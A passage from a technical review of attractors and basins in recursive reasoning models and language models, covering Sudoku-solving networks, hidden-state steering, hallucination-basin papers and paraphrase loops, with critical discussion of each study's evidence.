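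During training, the model receives a correction after every segment, but the correction does not reach back into earlier segments. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut by assuming that a correct solution is a fixed point, meaning that further segments leave it unchanged.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption that the model keeps a solution once it has found one. This held for the hard test puzzles. They then made much easier puzzles by blanking out one row or a single cell of a complete grid. On these, the model kept the solution stable only about 75% of the time. It often found the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and it never solved some puzzles with only one blank cell.

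Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to training only on very hard ones, which gave the model little practice with nearly complete grids. They gave the model an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. In terms of basins, the easier puzzles taught the model to pull nearby states toward the solution and keep them there.

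### Four kinds of trajectory

The model's error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, the error typically drops to a fairly low level and stays there for many segments, after which it either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. Ren and Liu plotted the states along the two directions in which they varied most and sorted the trajectories by eye.

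| Kind | Path of the state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | reaches the solution within a few segments | right |
| Non-trivial success | lingers near one point, then jumps to the solution | right |
| Trivial failure | wanders or oscillates | wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | settles at a fixed point | wrong |

They concluded that the HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning, because it settles at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state. They did not report how common each kind of trajectory was.

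The Tiny Recursive Model is a smaller relative of the HRM and uses one network for both roles. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 4,320 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles that one such model still got wrong after a budget averaging 6,400 steps per puzzle. Only 239 of these runs, or 5.5%, had almost stopped moving, while 4,073 kept moving irregularly.

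The researchers estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian matrix for the 239, the same stability test used to check whether autoencoders had stored photographs as attractors. Every estimate was below 1, which indicates an attractor, although the calculation had converged for only 128 of them. Wrong fixed points therefore exist, but they accounted for few of this model's failures. The moving failures were also persistent, since only 0.13% of those runs ended in a valid answer after a random change as large as the state itself.

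A state can give a right answer without settling. On other kinds of puzzle, Shi and colleagues found a cycle of three states that ended in a right answer and a cycle of seven that ended in a wrong one.

### Between a true and a false attractor

To study how attractors compete, Ren and Liu chose a puzzle on which the model's state had lingered near a false point before jumping to the solution. They restarted the model from many points on a plane containing both the false point and the solution. When it started closer to the solution, it reached the right answer in one or two segments. When it started closer to the false point, its state moved there and stayed for a long and variable number of segments, sometimes permanently. A clear boundary separated the two regions.

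However, the false point may not be a true attractor. In the original run, the state left it even though the model adds no noise, and a state in an attractor's basin can't leave without a disturbance. The false point could instead be a region where the state moves very slowly, like the temporary clusters of tokens in the simplified model of attention. Starting points that never led to the solution are better evidence of a real attractor, but a run of limited length can't rule out a late escape. The plane also covers only a small part of the state space, since the state has 512 numbers for each of the 81 cells.

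### Escaping from a wrong basin

One way to try to escape a wrong fixed point is to change the state at random. Ren and Liu found that this usually disrupted the HRM's state and only occasionally helped. Shi and colleagues tried it on the 239 nearly stationary failures, making 16 random changes at each of seven sizes and then running 64 more steps. Every run ended with the same wrong answer, yet after the largest changes only 6.8% of the states had returned to their original neighbourhood. Many different states therefore produce the same wrong answer, so the region to escape from is much larger than the neighbourhood of one fixed point.

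Random changes to the starting state worked better, but their advantage fell sharply if the researchers waited just two steps to make them. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a model from random starting states, with a little noise at every step. Each new start gives the model another chance to land in the right basin. It solved 93.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles from one start and 99.8% when the researchers selected an answer from 128 starts.

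Ren and Liu kept the HRM's starting state the same but relabelled the digits throughout each puzzle, for example turning every 3 into a 7, and reversed the relabelling in the answer. The relabelled puzzle is logically the same, but the model has a separate vector for each digit, so F becomes a different map with different basins. A start that leads to a wrong answer in one version may lead to the right one in another. Ren and Liu used nine relabelled versions of each puzzle.

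They also ran ten checkpoints, copies of the model saved about 1,000 training steps apart. The checkpoints' weights differ slightly, so their basins differ too. They chose the answer by majority vote among the runs that had halted on their own. The table shows the resulting accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Training puzzles | One run | Ten checkpoints | Relabelled digits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
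| Hard only | 55.0% | 64.2% | 73.2% | 85.4% |
| Hard and easier | 59.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 96.9% |

These gains alone don't prove that wrong basins caused the errors, because voting helps whenever different runs make different mistakes. The easier puzzles added 4.9 points to a single run but 11.5 points when combined with the other two methods. This fits the basin explanation, because a stable solution helps only if some run reaches it.

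On mazes, Ren and Liu found wrong attractors only rarely. The HRM failed there mainly because it didn't stay at the right answer. Using ten checkpoints raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while swapping the start and end of each maze raised it only to 76.7%.

Shi and colleagues changed the landscape more selectively by adding a tentative digit to the puzzle as if it were a clue and restarting the model. In one example, a wrong state that had been nearly stationary then moved by 22.5% of its length in a single step. For small models of 4 × 4 Sudoku, they also proved that a gradual change to the input can make a wrong attractor merge with an unstable fixed point and vanish. This is like tilting a curve until a dip and the neighbouring hilltop become one continuous slope. Searching over tentative digits and equivalent versions of each puzzle raised the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy from 86.0%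 to 99.7% without checking answers against the rules.

### False attractors and rule conflicts

Ren and Liu proposed that false attractors are local optima of a count of rule conflicts. They calculated this count by adding up the extra copies of each digit in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. A grid that obeys the rules scores 0, and a grid with one wrong digit scores 3, because that digit creates a duplicate in its row, column and box.

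On the plane from the restart experiment, the false point lay in a shallow minimum of this count. Along the line from there to the solution, the count rose slightly and then fell to 0. A process that accepted only decreases in the count would therefore get stuck at the false point. Ren and Liu warn that it would be premature to say that the model minimises the count. A map of the count on one plane doesn't show that the count never rises as the state updates.

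The conflict count can also miss wrong answers. Suppose a correct grid has 1 and 2 in one row and 2 and 1 directly below them in another, forming the corners of a rectangle that covers two boxes. Swapping the 1s and 2s gives another grid without conflicts. Each puzzle has only one solution, so at least one of these corners must be a clue, and the new grid contradicts it. If the corners are corrected one at a time, the first correction raises the count from 0 to 3.

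Shi and colleagues found a wrong, nearly stationary state with this property in a Tiny Recursive Model. Its grid had no conflicts in any row, column or box, but one of the clues had changed, so its conflict count would be the same as the solution's. Adding a penalty for changed clues would make the count a perfect check for Sudoku, but only because the game has complete, explicit rules.

### Are false attractors mixtures of stored solutions?

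A mixture state in a Hopfield network combines known stored patterns, but no such components have been identified for the HRM's false attractors. Neither Ren and Liu nor Shi and colleagues tested whether these attractors combine stored solutions, so calling them mixture states would be only an analogy.

The rectangle example shows that a plausible wrong grid can arise from the rules of Sudoku without a second stored solution. A false attractor might also combine partial solutions to the same puzzle, each satisfying some of the clues. This would be a kind of mixture, though not of patterns stored during training.

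A researcher could test the analogy by comparing wrong grids with the training solutions, including the altered copies used in training. Two unrelated grids agree at 9 of their 81 cells on average, so a mixture should agree with several training solutions at many more cells than that. A researcher could also vary the number of training puzzles, because three-pattern mixtures in Hopfield's model stop being stable well before the memories do as more patterns are stored.

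### Designs that seek fixed points

Several 2026 designs make convergence an explicit goal, but none guarantees convergence to the right answer, because their theorems are about the repeated map, not the rules of the puzzle.

In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) loop a transformer block until its state almost stops changing. They prove that the state stays bounded, and that it converges to a unique fixed point if the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together. A contraction can't have a second attractor, but training doesn't ensure that the update is a contraction, and the state oscillated on some inputs.

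The proposed remedy is damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value. Suppose a deviation from a fixed point reverses direction and grows by 20% at every step. Half-steps instead multiply it by 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 = −0.1, so it shrinks to a tenth of its size each step. Damping doesn't move the fixed points, so it can stabilise a wrong one as well as a right one.

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) introduced Attractor Models, in which a numerical solver searches for the fixed point and stops at a set tolerance or after a maximum number of steps. Training favours maps that converge but doesn't guarantee convergence. In a small language model of this type, 99.7% of tokens converged within the step limit, though this figure doesn't measure whether the predictions were right. On Sudoku-Extreme, accuracy was 91.4% with 27 million parameters and 54.3% with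 7 million.

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues, 2026) proves the strongest convergence theorem. Its model keeps each cell's vector at length 1 and moves it a fraction λ of the way toward the original input's vector before each application of the block. Under mild conditions, a fixed point exists for any λ between 0 and 1. If λ is close enough to 1, there is only one fixed point, and almost every starting state leads to it.

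Zela and colleagues tested this on 32 puzzles, with eight starting states each. With λ above 0.8, all eight runs on every puzzle ended at the same point, but the endpoints no longer solved the puzzles once λ exceeded 0.7. A model can therefore be certain to converge and still be wrong. With λ near 1, the block receives almost nothing except the original input at each step, so looping adds little to a single pass. Huang and colleagues found that even a 64-layer model without loops solved only 2.6% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Zela and colleagues had trained their model at λ = 0.47, so part of the failure may come from changing λ afterwards.

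*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can remove wrong fixed points, but offers no convergence guarantee. The model feeds its proposed solution back in as an input and refines it while removing noise. Conventional training uses proposals made in a single pass. When run repeatedly, a model trained this way settled on wrong answers with growing confidence and solved only 32.6% of puzzles.

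The new method, Fixed-Point Forcing, runs the model for several steps during training and then teaches it to move from the resulting state toward the right answer. Average accuracy rose to 99.2%. Like unlearning in Hopfield networks, the method works on states the network reaches by itself, but it uses the known solution as the target.

| Design | Convergence guarantee | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy |
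|---|---|---|
| Fixed-Point Reasoners | only if the map is a contraction | 94.2% |
| Attractor Models | none in general | 91.4% |
| Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners | from almost any start if λ is close to 1 | 96.6% |
| Flow Reasoning Models | none | 99.2% |

The accuracies are not directly comparable because Zela and colleagues trained on 5,000 distinct puzzles instead of 1,000. When they trained a Fixed-Point Reasoner under their own conditions, it reached 78.4% accuracy.

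Two other designs aim for stability. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, added training penalties that push the state toward a stable equilibrium, and reached 93.7%. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with one version that has a fixed point whatever the weights are. But this doesn't guarantee that the state reaches the fixed point or that the answer there is right.

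After suitable training, convergence can still help to detect errors. In Helbling and colleagues' model, the size of the last change separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance after conventional training, but almost perfectly after training with Fixed-Point Forcing. The researchers stress that this measure is not a formal certificate. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most settled of several runs worked well in their model. In the standard Tiny Recursive Model, this could do worse than a majority vote, because a settled run might be in a wrong attractor.

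Zela and colleagues found that the direction of the final state also differed between solved and unsolved puzzles. On solved puzzles, the vectors of the clue cells ended at about 52° from their input vectors, compared with about 65° on unsolved ones, and the two groups hardly overlapped. A user could detect a wrong answer from this angle without knowing the solution, but would first need solved and unsolved examples to learn which angles indicate a wrong answer.

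## Hidden-state basins and false statements in language models

An ordinary language model doesn't apply one map repeatedly, but several groups report that its hidden states fall into basins, and some argue that false statements come from these basins. The groups don't all mean the same thing by "basin".

### A basin without a fixed point

Suppose three successive layers multiply a number by 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and each layer then applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.9 both end near 1, less than 0.0001 apart. Inputs of −0.05 and 0.05 are also 0.1 apart, but they end 1.64 apart, on opposite sides of zero. The positive numbers behave like a basin with its edge at 0, although no positive number is a fixed point of all three layers.

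In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) looked for such edges in trained networks by calculating how much the whole network amplifies a tiny change in its input. In narrow networks that sorted points into two classes, ridges of strong amplification ran along the boundary between the classes, with a basin on either side. A network that recognised handwritten digits made more errors where amplification was strong. The ridges disappeared as the networks got wider, but wide networks could still sort their inputs, so a network can give firm answers without basins of this kind.

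A basin in this sense is a region where small changes to the state hardly affect the result, surrounded by regions where they affect it a lot. The state doesn't have to converge, and nobody has to have stored anything.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the Jacobian matrix of every layer in three language models and found that every layer amplifies small changes in some directions. Across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, however, about seven of the 4,096 directions dominated the response to a small change. In OLMo 3 7B, the number was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so the narrowing is mostly learned.

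A push in a random direction has only about 4% of its length within any given set of seven directions, so most of it has little effect, whether or not the state lies in a basin. This alone makes a model look robust, so a convincing test has to compare random pushes with meaningful ones.

### What happens after a push

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid while the model processed one sentence. They describe the states' paths through the later layers as self-correcting, with "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar recovery. After the researchers added a vector to the hidden state, the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states shrank again over later layers.

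A shrinking angle is weak evidence of correction, because hidden states usually grow longer from layer to layer, so a push of fixed size becomes relatively smaller even if no layer counteracts it. But *Detecting the Disturbance* also measured the push's component along its original direction, without dividing by the length of the state, and this component also shrank. Later layers must therefore have cancelled part of the push, though they may also have turned some of it into changes in other directions.

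One mechanism for this does not require an attractor. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to subtract part of what the previous layer just added. The two contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Such a layer would also remove part of an artificial push to the hidden state, without pulling the state toward any stored item.

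Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared random and meaningful pushes. In six models, they rotated an early hidden state toward a chosen direction, kept its length the same, and measured the change near the end of the network. Rotations had little effect up to a certain angle, after which the response grew quickly. They then compared rotations toward a single concept, such as gender or wealth, with rotations toward a mixture of two.

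The measurements fitted a formula in which the strengths of a push along two directions, each raised to the power p, add up to a threshold. With p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions takes effect at the same size as either one alone, as it would if only the size of the push mattered. The fitted value was about 2.3, which means that a mixture needs a push about 5% larger. For random directions, p was close to 2.

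The effect is small, but all six models showed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute it to models packing more concepts into a hidden state than it has dimensions. The concepts then interfere slightly, so the layers have to filter out this noise while letting real signals through. This filter would protect single concepts, whereas an associative memory restores whole stored items.

### Basins around real text

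*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for basins. The researchers studied four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took a hidden state from real text, rotated it in a full circle without changing its length, and sent every point on the circle through one or more layers. At each point they measured how much the layers lengthened the vector and spread neighbouring points apart.

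Around real hidden states, the layers lengthened vectors only moderately and kept neighbouring points close together. Further around the circle, they lengthened vectors much more and spread neighbouring points much further apart. To check whether any vector with similar statistics would behave like a real state, the researchers created synthetic states with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Many layers shortened the synthetic states, which rarely happens to real ones. This difference separated real from synthetic states almost perfectly in each model's best layer, but little better than chance in the last layers of Llama and Qwen.

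As the synthetic states passed through more layers, the model began to process them like real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, with the model moving an unnatural state into the region where states from real text lie. This differs from a memory repairing a damaged pattern, because a synthetic state has no original to return to.

The researchers then rotated one real state into another. A ridge of strong stretching usually separated the two, whereas pairs of synthetic states usually shared a single region. For many tests, they removed all preceding text except a start marker. The regions found in those tests must come from the model's weights, not the prompt, which makes them better candidates for stored content than the blends in a single attention step.

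However, the real states came from random tokens in ordinary documents, and almost any two had a ridge between them. The study did not compare memorized and unmemorized text, so the ridges aren't evidence that the model stored any of these states. In OLMo and some layers of Qwen, the exact opposite of a real state also lay in a smaller region of low growth. These opposites resemble the inverse patterns of a Hopfield network, but low growth alone doesn't show that other states move toward them.

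### Steering from one basin to another

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues argue that it works by moving the state over a ridge into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two low-stretch regions along the direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the hidden state into the refusal region only at the first token of the answer. The model refused, and many later hidden states also lay in the refusal region.

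Each new token depends on the text so far, and by then the text had already begun as a refusal. A model with no basins would probably have continued it in the same way, so the later states don't show that the region kept the hidden state inside it.

An experiment with languages gives stronger evidence because the researchers used the shape of the regions to choose an intervention in advance. They pushed hidden states from English text toward Chinese and compared two ways of setting the strength of the push. One used the same strength for every token, tuned on 1,000 examples. The other chose a strength for each token that would move the state to the point of least stretching in the next region, without checking what the model would write.

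| Method | Non-Chinese tokens | Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same tuned strength for every token | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Point of least stretching | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen by checking the output | 3.9% | 82.4% |

These figures are for web text outside Wikipedia, where the researchers had tuned the fixed strength. On Wikipedia text the gain was smaller, with non-Chinese tokens falling from 11.2% to 10.6%. The location of the low-stretch region therefore helps predict which push will work, though it is not the best place to aim. The regions in these experiments correspond to refusing, complying or writing in a particular language. The researchers did not look for regions corresponding to false statements.

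### Concept attractors

In most of *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) use "attractor" in a simpler sense, to mean the average hidden state at one layer for prompts about the same concept. They gave Llama 3.1 8B different prompts about the same topic and found that the hidden states had formed a cluster by a certain layer. For example, questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom produced hidden states that were close together at layer 24.

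Chytas and Singh suggest that the layers act as contractions. To support this, they looked for a single map that, when repeated, carries the initial vectors to the observed cluster. They searched only among contractions, so the result was bound to have an attractor. Even a map that sends every vector straight to the cluster's average meets the condition. The fit shows that a contraction could produce such a cluster, but the same model's Jacobians show that its actual layers also expand some directions.

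The clusters also appear at different depths, such as layer 19 for programming languages and layer 27 for natural languages. Unlike states at an attractor, hidden states that are close together at one layer do not necessarily stay there in later layers.

The averages are still useful. Subtracting the average for toxic text reduced toxicity, and adding the average for another programming language made the model translate code. Chytas and Singh also used the method to generate varied facts about famous people. A second model classified these facts as true about 20 percentage points more often than facts generated with ordinary random sampling. These results don't require an attractor, because adding an average shifts the state in a helpful direction whatever the layers do next.

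When the researchers converted the average for Narnia into its most strongly associated tokens, the list included "Tolkien". This looks a little like a mixture of memories, but ordinary association explains it equally well, because Tolkien, who wrote *The Lord of the Rings*, and C. S. Lewis, who wrote the Narnia books, often appear in the same texts.

### Swapping states between true and false answers

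In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) claims that false statements are stable basins which a model enters easily and leaves with difficulty. The experiments tested 61 prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. Some prompts asked for facts, some contained a false premise and others mentioned things that don't exist. The model completed each prompt 20 times with random sampling, and a program labelled the completions by searching for expected words.

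For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw", which is right, and more often "Yangon". The first-token probabilities were the same in every run because the prompt was the same. In most cases, the correct and false runs differed clearly after the first token.

Akarlar then used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Each patch changed one layer at the position of the first generated token, and the model continued from there. Each layer and direction had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts.

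| State inserted | Run that received it | Outcome counted | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a false run, same prompt | Correct | False answer | 54.2% to 87.5%, depending on the layer |
| From a correct run, same prompt | False | Correct answer | 4.2% to 33.3%, depending on the layer |
| From a correct run, different prompt | False | Correct answer | 12.5% |
| From another false run, same prompt | False | Correct answer | 12.5% |
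| None | New run | Correct answer | 10.4% |

Averaged over all layers, patching turned correct runs false 68.5% of the time and false runs correct 16.0% of the time. The 87.5% is the highest of 28 results, and the rate fell to 58.3% when Akarlar patched the same layer at the same step in a later experiment. The 33.3% is also the highest of 28, and with 24 trials its 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 53%. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory because the analysis did not correct for testing so many layers.

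A larger problem is that all the controls concern corrections. None measures how often a correct run would have turned false after a patch that carried no false answer, such as a state from another correct run. This matters because the model usually gets these prompts wrong. Across the 27 prompts, 297 of the 540 ordinary completions (55%) were false, and only 10.4% of the unpatched control runs were correct.

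The asymmetry Akarlar found could arise even if neither basin were deeper than the other. If a patch only disturbs the run and the model then falls back on its usual mix of answers, most correct runs would become false and few false runs would become correct. The asymmetry would then reflect how often the model is right about these prompts.

Patching also adds information about the generated token. The state at the first generated token contains information about that token, so patching in a state from a "Yangon" run adds some information about "Yangon". This can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong even if there is no basin. When Akarlar patched four steps instead of one, the correction rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3% and the corruption rate rose from 58.3% to 75.0%. Akarlar took the rise in corrections as a sign of a deep basin, but we would expect both rates to rise if each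 extra patch simply adds more information.

The rapid split between runs also has an ordinary explanation. The two runs differ from the first token on, and each continues from its own text. Once the text says that the capital is Yangon, a description of Yangon is the most likely continuation. Akarlar acknowledges that the experiments measure the consequences of the choice of first token, not the choice itself.

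### A ball around an average

*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) formally defines a hallucination basin using a reference state, which is the average hidden state for prompts that contain almost no information, such as "The" or "Hello". At a given layer, the basin is a ball around the reference state with two properties. A state that enters it stays inside through the later layers, and every state inside leads to the same output whatever the prompt was. A model in such a basin would therefore produce a generic answer instead of responding to the question.

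The paper's main theorem assumes that each layer in a block shrinks the distance to the reference state by at least a factor α below 1. After n layers, the distance is then at most αⁿ times its original limit. With α = 0.9 and 20 layers, the limit falls to about 12% of its original value. The theorem is correct, but it assumes the trapping it is supposed to explain, so its relevance to real models depends on whether their layers shrink distances in this way.

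A second theorem is meant to show that they do when attention is spread almost evenly over the text. The proof gives the factor as

α = N × (1 + A + F)

where N, A and F limit how much normalization, attention and the feed-forward network can stretch a difference between two states. The proof assumes that N is below 1 and concludes that α can be too. This doesn't follow, because N = 0.9 with A = F = 0.2 gives α = 1.26. The proof also places normalization after the addition of each layer's results, whereas the Llama models in the study normalize beforehand.

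By another theorem, the spread of hidden states for true answers, divided by the spread for false ones, is at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of valid answers plus one. The minimum ratio should therefore rise with the number of valid answers. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the ratio was 4.55 for questions with a single right answer and 1.45 for summaries, which have countless valid versions. If the constant differs between tasks, these measurements don't contradict the theorem, but then the theorem can't be used to predict which task has the higher ratio.

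For misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney prove that false states divide into several basins. They assume that the states form groups around distinct centres and assign each state to its nearest centre. Any set of points can be divided this way, and the proof doesn't consider how the states move from layer to layer.

### How well the basins detect false answers

In the detection experiments, Cherukuri and Varshney replaced the reference state at the centre of the basin with the average hidden state of false answers in the training examples. They also computed the average for true answers, and counted a new answer as suspicious if it was closer to the false average than to the true one. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

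| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue | FEVER | TruthfulQA | HaluEval summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | not tested | not tested | 0.94 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | not tested | not tested | 0.94 | not tested |

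The first two columns cover questions with short answers, and MuSiQue's questions take several steps to answer. FEVER consists of claims to check, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. In the small models, true and false answers separated well on short questions and poorly on summaries. Cherukuri and Varshney explain the small models' weak results on TruthfulQA by arguing that a model recalls a misconception as confidently as a fact, so the two look alike. But the two larger models separated true from false answers well on TruthfulQA and much less well on the HaluEval questions.

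The results table compares the score only with a version that takes the spread of each group into account, and that version performed almost equally well. The study did not compare the score with detectors from other research, such as those that check whether a model gives consistent answers, so the results don't show that thinking in terms of basins improves detection.

Even high scores would not show that basins exist, because two groups of states can be far apart without either attracting other states. On MuSiQue, the two groups were perfectly separated at layer 1 of the one-billion-parameter Llama model. A state that falls into a basin over many layers should become recognisable later, so such early separation suggests a difference in the text itself, such as the wording or length of the examples.

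To test causation, the researchers moved hidden states from true answers toward the average state for false answers during generation, and the estimated probability of a false answer rose. But this estimate came from a classifier they had trained to tell true answers from false ones using hidden states. Moving a state toward the false average raises the classifier's estimate even if the model's answer remains true. The test also used only five prompts.

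In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a related detector that converts each hidden state into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and defines the state's "potential energy" as the squared distance from the average of true examples. They report that the gap in this energy between false and true answers grows sharply in the late layers of Gemma 2 9B. Such a distance can be a useful warning sign, but unlike the energy of an associative memory, it can rise as the state updates.

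### Naming the false statement in advance

A spurious attractor matches no stored pattern, but some of these false statements probably do match one. Yangon was the capital of Myanmar until the mid-2000s, and many older texts call it the capital. A model that answers "Yangon" may be recalling text from its training data.

Prompts about invented things are better candidates for spurious attractors. Akarlar asked the model to complete a sentence about the "Edict of Valstrom", which never existed, and 19 of 20 completions were false. If a spurious attractor caused them, separate runs should produce the same invented details, much as a diffusion model returns to the same unfamiliar image. If the details differ in every run, the model is more likely to be guessing. The published counts record only whether each completion was false, so they don't show which of these happened.

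Akarlar also tried to forecast how often the model would be wrong, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The forecasts correlated strongly with the share of false completions (r = 0.78), but the correlation was not statistically significant within any of the three largest categories of prompt, so the forecasts mostly reflected the type of question. The method did not predict what the model would say.

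To test associative memory theory, a researcher would have to use what a model has stored to predict which false statement it will make. This is feasible in a small model trained on a known list of made-up facts, but none of these studies did it.

Even a correct forecast would not establish an attractor, because interference in a memory that is read only once can also produce a predictable wrong answer, as can a tendency to give the most common answer to a type of question. The forecast would have to be more accurate than forecasts based on either of these explanations. To test whether a blend of stored facts is also stable, as the Epanechnikov analogy requires, the researcher would push the hidden state away from the predicted false answer in many directions. The researcher would then measure whether later layers bring it back more reliably than they do for equally confident answers that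 are not blends.

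## Repeated text loops and conversations between models

Text can go through a whole model any number of times, unlike the hidden state of an ordinary transformer. For example, a person can ask a model to paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase the result, or let two models reply to each other. The text is then the state, and each output becomes part of the next input.

The same model can behave differently in such a loop depending on how the next input is built. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) divides the repeated map into the text given to the model, the model with its instructions and random sampling, and a rule for building the next input. The loop can return to exactly the same state if the rule replaces the old text with the new output, but not if it appends the output, because the text then keeps growing. Many practical systems keep only the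 most recent text, so older text eventually drops out.

### Paraphrases that alternate

A loop in which each output replaces the previous text must eventually repeat itself if the texts have a limited length and the model always gives the same output for the same input, because there are only finitely many texts. The cycle could be very long, though. If each of a million texts led to a randomly chosen one, the loop would typically end in a cycle of several hundred texts.

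In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found much shorter cycles. They had eight models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input. The texts tended to alternate between two similar wordings. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then "serves as a safeguard" again.

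To measure this, the researchers compared each text with the one two rounds earlier. They took the edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled between 0 and 1), averaged it over the rounds and subtracted the average from 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't show alternation. A comparison of all pairs of rounds gives stronger evidence, because texts from even rounds resembled each other more than they resembled texts from odd rounds.

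The alternation survived when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models. It also survived higher sampling temperatures, until the output became nonsense. Other changes weakened it:

| Change to the loop | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.73 |
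| Random insertions and deletions in 5% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even 0.67 is a high score, because a direct paraphrase differs from its source by 0.68 on average, which would give a score of 0.32. Passing on a random candidate instead of the most probable one also reduced the alternation, with little loss of meaning, so the cycle depends partly on the researchers' selection rule.

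Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to the task. A paraphrase must keep the meaning and change the wording, and the text from two rounds ago does both. When they also showed the model the version before the one it was paraphrasing, and required the new text to differ from both, the loop settled into a cycle of three versions. They expected other reversible tasks to produce cycles and tested four. The scores ranged from 0.65 for changing between informal and formal style to 0.87 for translating back and forth.

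Symmetric Hopfield networks that update all their neurons at once also end in cycles of at most two states, but no one has shown that these cycles and the paraphrasing loops have a common cause. The proof for Hopfield networks would apply to paraphrasing if the model always chose the most probable paraphrase and was exactly as likely to turn text A into text B as B into A. Wang and colleagues found that going back was much harder than going forward in the early rounds, and that the two became equally easy only later. The equal-likelihood condition therefore fails at the start of the loop, and the later measurements cover only the texts that the loop visited.

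### Pushing a loop somewhere else

A system in an attractor should return to it after a small disturbance. Kaplanski tested this by inserting text into 30-step loops, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. In the main experiments, the model continued a text and the loop appended each continuation to it. A program converted the most recent text at each step into a vector and grouped the vectors into clusters, which served as candidate basins.

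Inserting about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences, was enough for half of the loops to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt. Two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling. With 400 tokens, the rate was about 32 percentage points above this baseline. Text written to look like a natural continuation had much more effect than neutral, off-topic text, which had little.

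Whether the change lasted depended on how much text the loop kept. Kaplanski counted the loops that changed cluster at the insertion and were still outside their original cluster at the end. A stricter count included only those that ended in the cluster they had entered at the insertion.

| Text the loop keeps | Inserted tokens | Ended outside the original cluster | Ended in the cluster entered at the insertion |
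|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 36% | 16% |
| Everything | 400 | about 50% | below 50% |
| Everything | 1,500 | 74% to 79% | 51% |
| Everything | 2,000 | 74% to 79% | 32% |
| Everything | 3,000 | 74% to 79% | 41% |

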